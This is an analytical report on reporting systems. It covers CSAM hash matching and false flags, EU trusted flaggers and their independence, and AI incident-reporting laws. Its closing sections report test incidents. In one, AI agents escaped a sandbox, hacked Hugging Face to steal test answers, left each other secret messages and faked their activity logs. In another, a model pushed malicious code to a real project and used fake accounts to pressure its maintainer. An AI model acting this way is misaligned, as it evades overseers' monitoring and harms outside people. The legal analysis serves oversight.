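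Matching known images avoids most of these difficulties, because a person has already judged the image. Comparing a billion files with NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes takes about 12 quadrillion comparisons. If each comparison has a one in nine quintillion chance of producing an accidental match, the chance of any false match is about one in 750. The people who compiled the list may still have misjudged an image, and an exact match doesn't show why a user has the file, as Russo discovered.

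Looser fingerprints make more mistakes. EFF reports that LinkedIn used PhotoDNA to find 75 accounts that it reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021, but manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31. The other 44 flags, more than half, were wrong or at least unconfirmed. The tool could still be right about most of the images it scans. If LinkedIn had scanned ten million files, 44 mistakes would be about one in 230,000.

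Text is much harder to classify because the crime often lies in the intention. "I'm going to kill him" may be a threat, a line of dialogue or an expression of annoyance. In 2022 Ylva Johansson, then a European commissioner, wrote that software to detect adults grooming children would be 88% accurate before human review. EFF warned that at such rates, scanning billions of messages would produce millions of false flags. That depends on what "accurate" means. If 88% of flagged conversations are real grooming, reviewers have to dismiss 12 in every 100 flags. If the software misclassifies 12% of all innocent conversations, it would produce 120 million false flags for every billion innocent conversations it scans.

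### The cost of missing a case

Companies and child protection groups reply that a missed report can leave a child with an abuser. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a case in which the company reported a single known image. The police rescued three children and found that the account holder had much more material, was abusing children in his care and was providing them to others. A rule requiring several images before a report would have missed him. In another case, the account holder turned out to be a medical professional who was abusing patients.

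These examples show why a company should accept some false reports about images. An innocent family can recover from a short police inquiry more easily than a child can recover from more years of abuse. But Google chose the examples, and they don't show how many innocent people it reports for each child it helps.

The argument is weaker for rare crimes that a program infers from text. In the invented example, police who receive 10,000 false reports may not reach the 94 true ones in time, so a lower threshold could protect fewer people. The argument also has little bearing on what happens after the police clear someone. The San Francisco investigator had access to everything Google held on Mark and found no crime. Restoring his account then would have posed little risk to any child.

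### Redress in Europe and the United States

The Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decision. Suppose a platform removes a French mother's publicly posted holiday photograph and suspends her account after a notice from a trusted flagger. The platform must send her a statement of reasons, stating the facts it relied on, whether a notice prompted the decision, whether it used automation, and which law or term of service it believes she broke. She has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform cannot use software alone to decide her complaint, and must reverse its decision if the complaint shows it was wrong.

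If the platform rejects her complaint, she can take it to an out-of-court settlement body that a national coordinator has certified. She pays a nominal fee at most, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, but she can still go to court.

These rights would have given Mark and Cassio only limited help. The complaint and settlement rules cover platforms that spread content to the public, but generally not email or private photo storage. A company that stores private files must still give its user a statement of reasons, but for anything more, a European father in Mark's position would depend on Google's appeals process, data protection law or the courts. The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages offered another safeguard through its own rules on notice and remedies, which Google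 added to its help pages in February 2022. That exemption has lapsed, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds.

The Act also provides redress for removals and suspensions but not for reports to the police. A platform that alerts the police to a threat to someone's life does not have to tell the user. The police may still have the file even if the platform later restores the user's post.

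A person whom a company reports to the CyberTipline can do even less. The reporting statute gives that person no right to learn of the report, see it or correct it. The next section of the US Code, 2258B, protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports unless they acted with malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct. If prosecutors bring charges, the defendant can challenge the evidence, but someone the police clear never gets that chance. When Mark asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, the investigator said he could do nothing.

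A modest improvement would be to let the police send a clearance back through NCMEC and to require the company to have a different employee review the case, including the user's explanation. The company could still refuse the person as a customer, but it could no longer ignore the police's findings. Because companies would not have to search for anything, this requirement should avoid the constitutional problem that limits what Congress can demand of them.

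Irish police keep the email address, screen name and IP address from every NCMEC referral, even when the pictures are innocent. They admitted to ICCL that there might be no legal basis for keeping these details in such cases. RTÉ's *Gardaí defend policy of keeping data of cleared people* reports that the police later defended the practice and said that the database was separate and open only to a specialist unit. ICCL asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate. The Gist's *The Sandcastle Files* argues that if the police have no legal basis for keeping the data, they must consider whether the breach is serious enough to require telling the people concerned. A parent who does not know that a beach photograph led to a referral has no reason to ask the police to delete the data.

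## Independence and capture of those who report and receive

A flagger can send only accurate notices and still serve somebody else's interests through its choice of targets. Suppose a hotline reports death threats by the opposition's supporters but ignores those by the government's supporters. Every notice is correct, so a check for false reports would not reveal the bias.

Capture occurs when an outside interest leads a reporter or recipient to make a decision it would otherwise have made differently. It differs from bias and from financial dependence. Staff at a hotline are biased if they ignore some threats because they happen to share the government's politics. If a ministry pays most of the hotline's costs, the hotline depends on the ministry, which gives the ministry a way to apply pressure but doesn't show that it has done so.

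Capture of a flagger is hard to prove, because outsiders can see the notices it sends but not the ones it decides against sending. Accusations therefore tend to be based on who funds or runs the flagger, which is evidence of dependence but not of capture.

### What Article 22 leaves out

Article 22 requires independence only from platforms. Leaving out governments looks deliberate, since the Act's preamble lists police referral units and Europol as examples of possible flaggers. The European Commission's April 2026 list includes Malta's social welfare agency and the children's ombudsman of Upper Austria, both with government email addresses.

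The Act requires flaggers to work objectively, which could exclude an organisation that takes political instructions. But van de Kerkhof points out that applicants generally demonstrate objectivity with a record of successful notices, and that platforms have little interest in disagreeing with a flagger. If platforms accept an organisation's notices without checking them, its record will make it look objective even if it isn't.

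The European Commission's draft guidelines would fill part of the gap. According to the Commission's consultation page, only impartial organisations "free from political or other undue influence" would qualify. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, objects that the draft doesn't explain how coordinators should check this. The draft's template for yearly reports also has flaggers explain only how they stay independent of platforms.

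Governments may also influence the national coordinators who award the status. Van de Kerkhof worries that where the rule of law is weakening, a coordinator could certify organisations that threaten free expression, and their status would be valid across the EU. In one of the paper's examples, a Hungarian flagger reports an advertisement with LGBT content, which a 2021 Hungarian law restricts, and a careless platform removes it everywhere. The platform could instead block it only in Hungary. The Act also treats content as illegal only if the national law it breaks complies with EU law, but van de Kerkhof doubts that platforms and flaggers are equipped to judge that.

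### Platforms and rights holders

Platforms have most influence over flaggers in the voluntary schemes they run themselves, where they choose the flaggers and can drop any that become a nuisance. The statutory status protects flaggers against this, because a platform cannot refuse to deal with an organisation that a coordinator has certified. Van de Kerkhof considers this protection especially useful now that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are cutting back on moderation to win political favour.

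Platforms can still fund flaggers, and the draft guidelines would allow it. Flaggers are short of money, which makes such funding harder to refuse. A charity that relied on Meta for half its budget might hesitate to publish figures showing that Meta ignored its notices.

Copyright bodies openly work for their members, so an anti-piracy firm that reports pirated films for a studio is doing its job. But commercial interest could make it careless about lawful uses, such as a short clip in a review. The same applies to CropLife Lietuva, a Lithuanian pesticide trade body that is a trusted flagger for illegal products. Removing advertisements for counterfeit pesticides protects farmers as well as the members' sales, but the body would be abusing its position if it reported cheap but lawful competitors.

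That kind of abuse would at least leave a record of inaccurate notices, which platforms could reject and pass to the coordinator. There would be no similar record if a hotline quietly avoided reporting its funder.

### REspect! and the money from ministries

The first German trusted flagger was REspect!, a hotline run by the youth foundation of Baden-Württemberg. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, certified it in October 2024 for areas including illegal speech and cyber violence. Critics saw this as the start of state censorship by proxy. The regulator had added to their concern by announcing that platforms could now quickly remove hate and fake news, much of which is lawful. It later clarified that it meant only illegal content.

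The critics had a point about the hotline's funding. In its report for 2025, REspect! im Netz (2026) acknowledges funding from the federal family ministry and its Bavarian counterpart. The hotline's website states, also correctly, that a civil society organisation runs it and that it is not a state service. The hotline is therefore outside the state but depends on public funds.

The regulator's decision describes the foundation's four-member board, its 20 trustees and the department that contains the hotline. It attaches conditions, including one on fundamental changes to how the hotline processes cases, and reserves the right to revoke the status. REspect! kept its certification and was still on the Commission's list in April 2026. It was taking reports from the public in October 2026. A Bundestag paper lists REspect! alongside three more German organisations that the regulator certified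 in June 2025.

None of this proves that REspect! is independent, since the body that certified it is a federal agency. But its funding doesn't prove capture either. A useful test would compare how it treats similar threats against ministers and opposition politicians, but the totals in its yearly reports don't allow that comparison.

Public funding can also threaten a flagger's independence after an election. In March 2026, education minister Karin Prien announced that all grants from the €191 million-a-year programme "Demokratie leben" would lapse by the end of the year, before a relaunch with new priorities. *Auf Linie bringen* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2026) reports that those affected include HateAid, another trusted flagger, and that recipients say the decision targets groups the government dislikes. A new government may have ordinary reasons to redesign a grant programme, but a flagger that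 expects to reapply for its grant has a reason to avoid annoying the minister.

### When the state sends a notice instead of an order

European human rights law allows a state to restrict speech only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Van de Kerkhof is mainly concerned that a public body can avoid this test by sending the platform a notice. The platform then weighs the user's rights, and it may give in because the state could later punish it for something else. Private flaggers raise a milder version of the problem, since fundamental rights do not bind them directly and they cannot threaten regulatory sanctions.

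No EU court has ruled on this, so van de Kerkhof turns to cases from Israel and the United States. Israel's Supreme Court considered requests from a state cyber unit to remove posts by Palestinians. It held that the requests were acts of the state and needed a legal basis, but it found no direct violation of free expression because there was no proof that platforms had stopped making their own decisions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to White House requests about Covid-19 misinformation because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had coerced the platforms.

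The Dutch interior ministry flagged election disinformation to Facebook and Twitter. Facebook did not act on those notices, but it restored officials' accounts and posts when the ministry asked. Five requests are too few to support general conclusions, but they show that a platform can refuse a government when the law is unclear.

Article 22 offers more protection than the old informal arrangements. Flaggers may use the statutory channel only for illegal content, and users can complain about a removal. But Van de Kerkhof finds gaps. Amazon, Facebook and Instagram planned to bring certified flaggers into their existing systems, which often also accept reports about breaches of a platform's own rules. A public body could use such a system to get a lawful post removed.

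The complaints system can also hide a flagger's mistakes. Suppose a platform removes a post after a flagger reports it as illegal hate speech. The author complains, and the platform concludes that the post is legal but breaches its terms of service. The post stays down, and because the complaint failed, the coordinator may never learn that the flagger was wrong about the law.

*Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) raises many of the same concerns. EFF and ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, want coordinators generally to refuse trusted flagger status to law enforcement authorities, which can already use formal orders. They also want the guidelines to warn against organisations unduly close to government and to acknowledge that platforms may check flaggers' notices less thoroughly. Neither group wants to abolish the mechanism, and they ask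 for better protection for charities that face abusive campaigns because of their flagging.

The Commission replies that platforms remain responsible for verifying whether content is illegal, and that coordinators can withdraw trusted flagger status. Flaggers have also defended their role. In HateAid's *Statement from Trusted Flaggers on the Digital Services Act negotiations* (2021), 21 civil society groups said their flagging complements defending human rights and supporting victims. They feared that disproportionate reporting duties would keep charities out.

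The defenders are right that free expression is at stake on both sides, since a woman who leaves a platform because of rape threats can no longer speak there. This is a good reason to prioritize notices about threats, but a weaker reason to let a police force send them as a trusted flagger, because the police could use a formal order or an ordinary notice that makes the illegality clear.

### The proposal for Frontex

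On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. A new Online Monitoring and Response Centre would do this work. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content, under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, or to hand over information about a user, under Article 10.

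Jahangir reports that the centre's remit would extend beyond advertisements for people smuggling to disinformation, the use of migration as a political weapon and other "hybrid" threats. Much of that material is lawful. Frontex could send priority notices only about illegal content, but it could also collect and analyse the lawful material and work with countries outside the EU on responses to what it found.

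Paragraph 31 of the Commission's own draft guidelines seems to support the opposite conclusion. It advises coordinators that national authorities with the power to order removals "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". A department of such an authority may qualify only if it has enough autonomy and no power to issue orders. In one of the draft's examples, a coordinator rightly turns down a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell whether it was sending them a notice or an order.

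A coalition of 28 rights groups wants the Commission to withdraw its proposal to give Frontex trusted flagger status (EFF, *Civil Society Letter Urges Commission to Withdraw Proposal Giving Frontex Powers*, 2026). The groups predict that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would assess an EU agency's requests independently, and that affected users would have proper redress. In *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, Gullo (2026) also objects to Frontex's human rights record.

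*EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), a coalition's guest article for EDRi, claims that trusted flagger status would effectively give Frontex extrajudicial powers to police the internet. This overstates the power, because a platform may reject a flagger's notice. The article is more persuasive about the risk to people who use social media to share their stories or show solidarity with migrants. It also notes that in 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor banned the EU's asylum agency from monitoring social media.

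The Commission defends the plan by saying that smuggling networks use social media to organise crossings and are becoming more professional. According to The Next Web's *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* (2026), social media played a central role when thousands of migrants entered the Spanish exclave of Ceuta within a few hours in July. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Frontex would have to apply like anyone else, though she expected regulators to approve it because of its "special expertise". The Commission also says its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order.

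Paragraph 31 doesn't settle the matter, because its wording covers national authorities that can issue orders, whereas Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft that hasn't been adopted. But the paragraph's reasoning applies fairly well to Frontex, because a platform that receives a notice from Frontex will know that refusing could lead the agency to request an order about the same post.

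Frontex is based in Warsaw, so the Polish coordinator would presumably handle its application. The coordinator would have to judge the agency's objectivity after the Commission, through Virkkunen, had publicly said what result it expected.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who opposes the plan, accepts that removing smugglers' advertisements is legitimate. Frontex could already report them through the ordinary channel. Trusted flagger status would give its notices priority, so the Commission would need to show that slow handling of ordinary notices is the problem. The critics' fears about Frontex are still predictions, since it has not yet sent any notices as a trusted flagger.

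### NCMEC's funders

NCMEC depends on the government for money and on companies for reports. Government funding made up about 68% of its income in 2022, and federal appeals courts have treated it as part of the government. That doesn't make it captured, because Congress openly assigned NCMEC its task by law and the government funds it to carry out that task.

News outlets reported in February 2025 that NCMEC had removed documents mentioning transgender children from its website after the Trump administration threatened its funding. If the coverage is accurate, the government used its funding of NCMEC to change what the organization told the public, which meets the definition of capture. The coverage does not show that the government has influenced which CyberTipline reports NCMEC escalates or where it sends them.

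Technology companies also support NCMEC. Microsoft donated its PhotoDNA software in 2009, and Meta paid for the launch of Take It Down, a NCMEC service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves removed. Both companies send reports to the CyberTipline, so NCMEC has to judge the work of its own supporters.

NCMEC has nevertheless criticised large companies in public, both in its yearly list of poor reporters and in its testimony about Meta in New Mexico. Testifying under oath left it less room to be tactful than it has in an annual report, but the criticism still suggests that Meta's money has not silenced it.

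Some of its conduct looks softer. It wrote an overly gentle letter to a company about mistaken reports, and it revised the 2025 total for AI-related reports without explanation, removing the mention of Amazon. The revision spared Amazon some embarrassment, but it also corrected a figure that had misled journalists and politicians. Nothing published shows that Amazon asked for the change.

The gentle letter also has an innocent explanation, which is that NCMEC must avoid directing companies' searches. NCMEC's dependence on companies' cooperation probably matters more than their donations. Companies scan and supply details voluntarily, so NCMEC has reason to stay on good terms even with those that donate nothing.

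### Safeguards against capture

The simplest safeguard is to ensure that those who send priority notices cannot order removals. GNI wants to delete paragraph 31's exception for autonomous departments because the draft doesn't define sufficient autonomy. It also wants to exclude all law enforcement bodies, since a police unit that cannot issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. GNI overstates the contrast between notices and Article 9 orders when it says that the orders require judicial oversight, because administrative authorities can also issue them. But an order at least has a stated legal basis that a user can challenge.

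Published notices would help outsiders spot patterns. The draft's template for yearly reports includes details of each notice, including the law the flagger relied on, whether the platform disputed the notice and what action the platform took. The draft also recommends telling users when a trusted flagger's notice led to a restriction, which van de Kerkhof says the Act does not require. GNI would add whether the flagger was a government body, and would have platforms publish separate acceptance rates for government and other flaggers. Those rates would need to be compared between flaggers that work on similar content, since notices about hate speech are easier to dispute than notices about fraud.

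A flagger with several funders can keep operating if it loses one. Few charities in this field have several, so advising them to diversify may not achieve much. Longer grants would be more realistic, particularly if a body outside the ministry awarded them and they ran past the next election.

Fixed terms force a fresh review of an organisation whose leadership or funding has changed. GNI criticises the draft for allowing indefinite status, though Ireland already limits it to three years. GNI proposes that government-affiliated flaggers reapply every two years and meet minimum standards, such as a given share of precise and well-supported notices. It does not say whether a charity funded by a ministry would count as affiliated. If it did, REspect! and Frontex would both have to reapply every two years, although their relationships with the state are very different. Two years is also rather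 short for a small charity that spent 200 staff hours on its first application.

Audits are the best way to find cases that a captured organisation chose to ignore. REspect! receives reports from the public, so an auditor could take a random sample of them, hide the political affiliation of the people involved where possible, and check whether the hotline passed on similar posts at similar rates. An auditor could also check whether NCMEC treats incomplete reports from companies that fund it differently from those of other companies. This would require only the correspondence and report records, not the images.

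## What AI incident laws require companies to report

The older reporting systems cover apparent crimes and illegal posts, but when an AI model deceives its developer or breaks into a server during a test, there may be no criminal to report. Most of the reporting triggers lawmakers have written for AI models apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Capabilities, flaws, near misses and incidents

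Suppose a company's model can write software that locks a hospital out of its own records. That is a dangerous capability, even if nobody ever asks for the software. The company trains the model to refuse, but the refusals fail when a user splits the request into small, innocent-looking steps. This weakness is a flaw. If a criminal exploits it to attack a hospital and the hospital's security team blocks the attack in time, the event is a near miss. If the team is a day late and the hospital has to cancel operations, the event is an incident.

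A regulator that hears about the capability or the flaw can still help to prevent the attack. After the incident, it can only limit the damage and try to prevent the next one. Earlier reports rest on weaker evidence, though, because calling a capability dangerous requires a judgement about what other people might do with a model, while a cancelled operation is a fact. The company can find capabilities and flaws through its own tests, but it may never learn of the near miss because that happened on the hospital's network.

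Public databases and laws differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts "near harm" events, with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition requires actual harm. Legislators have mostly followed the OECD, using terms such as "serious incident" and "critical safety incident".

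### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its reporting duty covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

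- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

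Only the fourth type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed, and whether it has occurred depends on how catastrophic risk is defined. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

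The hospital attack would probably not qualify, because a human criminal directed it and only enormous losses would count. A chatbot that helped a user poison one colleague would not qualify either, even if the colleague died.

To meet opponents' concerns, legislators limited some of the bill's categories to events that actually cause harm and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

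The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the period starts at discovery, a company that finds an incident late because of poor monitoring also has a later deadline. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer may therefore first hear of a problem from a customer.

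A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could fit this into a paragraph. As with the CyberTipline, the law does not require most of what an investigator would want, such as the instructions the model received and the logs of what it did.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports.

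Companies disclose information about capabilities separately from incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. They must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability long before an incident, but the clause that lets the state share incident reports with the federal government does not mention them.

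### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives companies only 72 hours to report one, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The reports will also be exempt from public records law. Companies will report to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

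Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and uses the same definition. A company that operates in all three states can therefore decide once whether an event counts as an incident, and it will probably work to New York's deadline.

Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and in November both New York and California were expanding their own arrangements. A federal reporting rule could also work alongside SB 53, which allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's.

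### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

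Both articles concern a "serious incident", which means an event that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The colleague's poisoning would probably count, because the definition includes indirect harm, and so would a cancelled hospital operation that caused a patient to suffer badly. The blocked attack on the hospital would not count.

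Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider has two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone died, and 15 in most other cases.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. It repeats the limits of two, ten and 15 days and adds a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. Companies that sign, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, also commit to updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to a final report within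 60 days after that.

The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026. Article 73, however, depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. The Commission proposed postponing those rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 applies to almost no systems yet.

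| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
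| Can it apply before harm? | Only for some deception by a model | Same as SB 53 | No | Unclear for cyberattacks |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records law | Exempt from records law | Confidentiality rules apply | Confidentiality rules apply |
| December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Waiting for the high-risk rules | In force |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of California's definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in a closed computing environment. Agents built on two of the models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later.

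Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the four categories. The fourth requires that OpenAI's models deceived the company, and it was unclear in July whether they had hidden anything or had only used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. The incident also had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which was the hardest condition to meet because the attack caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing 50 deaths.

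The state agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that makes this less clear. It found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. Even so, a company has to report such an episode only if it decides that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

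### A real software project in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs.

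This was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report it under SB 53, and the case is easier than Hugging Face. The first three categories again do not apply because there was no harm. The fourth requires deception "against the frontier developer" that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, but the fake accounts deceived a stranger, and the institute, rather than Anthropic, was running the test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment, but SB 53 does not cover dishonesty towards outsiders. Had the RAISE Act been in force, the result would have been the same because it copies SB 53's definition.

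The institute had no duty under either law, since both apply to developers. If a government tester discovers a reportable incident, the developer's 15 days presumably begin when the tester tells the developer, although the statute does not address this.

The European position is less clear. Nobody was harmed, so there was no "serious incident" and Article 55 alone would not require a report. But the Code of Practice lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies should report within five days, and submitting malicious code to a stranger's project is at least an attempted cyberattack. The Code does not make clear whether a harmless attempt counts as a serious breach, or whether the five-day limit can apply to something outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is also debatable whether European rules apply to a test in Britain of a model with its safeguards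 switched off. A cautious company that had signed the Code would send a short report anyway.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses that their models had helped to find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to a New York Times story that Digg summarised in December, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced new safeguards and restrictions on access to the findings, but did not announce a pause.

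The companies had found a flaw in other people's systems and, in the process, a dangerous capability in their own models. Nobody had used either to cause harm, so there was no incident or near miss. None of SB 53's four categories applies, and the same is true in New York and Illinois. Article 55's reporting duty does not apply either.

The American definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover even the risk that a model will help a human team break widely used encryption, however much damage could follow. Expert-level help counts only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a company thought its models might attack such encryption on their own, its quarterly summary to Cal OES should cover that. However, Cal OES is a state emergency office and has no obvious use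 for a cryptographic result.

The EU has a better route for reporting this sort of discovery. Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks, including its ability to assist cyberattacks. They update the report if new findings undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. A major cryptographic discovery might well undermine that case, depending on details that the companies have good reason to keep secret, including whether the models they sell in Europe can reproduce the work.

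Voluntary promises come closer to covering this case than American law does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. It did find a commitment on notifying governments that depends on the company's assessment of a model and doesn't require an incident first. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have acted on the same principle in 2026, when they told a government that could use the information. But the public knows about this only from a newspaper story and the companies' own statement.

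### Reports received and laws enforced

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Even then, a low number could mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies did not report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

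The public learned of the summer's attacks outside SB 53's reporting process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed cases in which their models had broken into outside systems, but none of these triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that the company's agents had also hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The two organizations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A regulator with a legal power to investigate would not have to accept these limits.

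The unofficial AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Greater press interest in AI may explain part of the rise. Most of the incidents would fall far below California's threshold.

Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the language in its safety framework was ambiguous. The complaint concerned OpenAI's published safety commitments, so its outcome would not show how the state treats a failure to report an incident. In November, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE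 Act*, 2026).

### Few binding rules, and almost none for near misses

Most governments outside the United States and China have issued provisions on general-purpose AI, but few of these are binding. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly used channels created under older rules for other purposes, and applied to the businesses those rules already covered. For example, a bank might have to tell its regulator that its AI system had failed, while the company that trained the underlying model had no duty to report to that regulator.

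The study also cites Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither requires companies to report near misses. They also found that neither law has a way to combine related events that are each too small to report, or lets an event qualify because its harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their 20 jurisdictions. California's fourth category partly covers near misses, since a model that deceives its developer may not have hurt anyone. But it covers only one type of behaviour and leaves out blocked attacks, stolen weights that nobody has yet misused, and escapes that end without injury.

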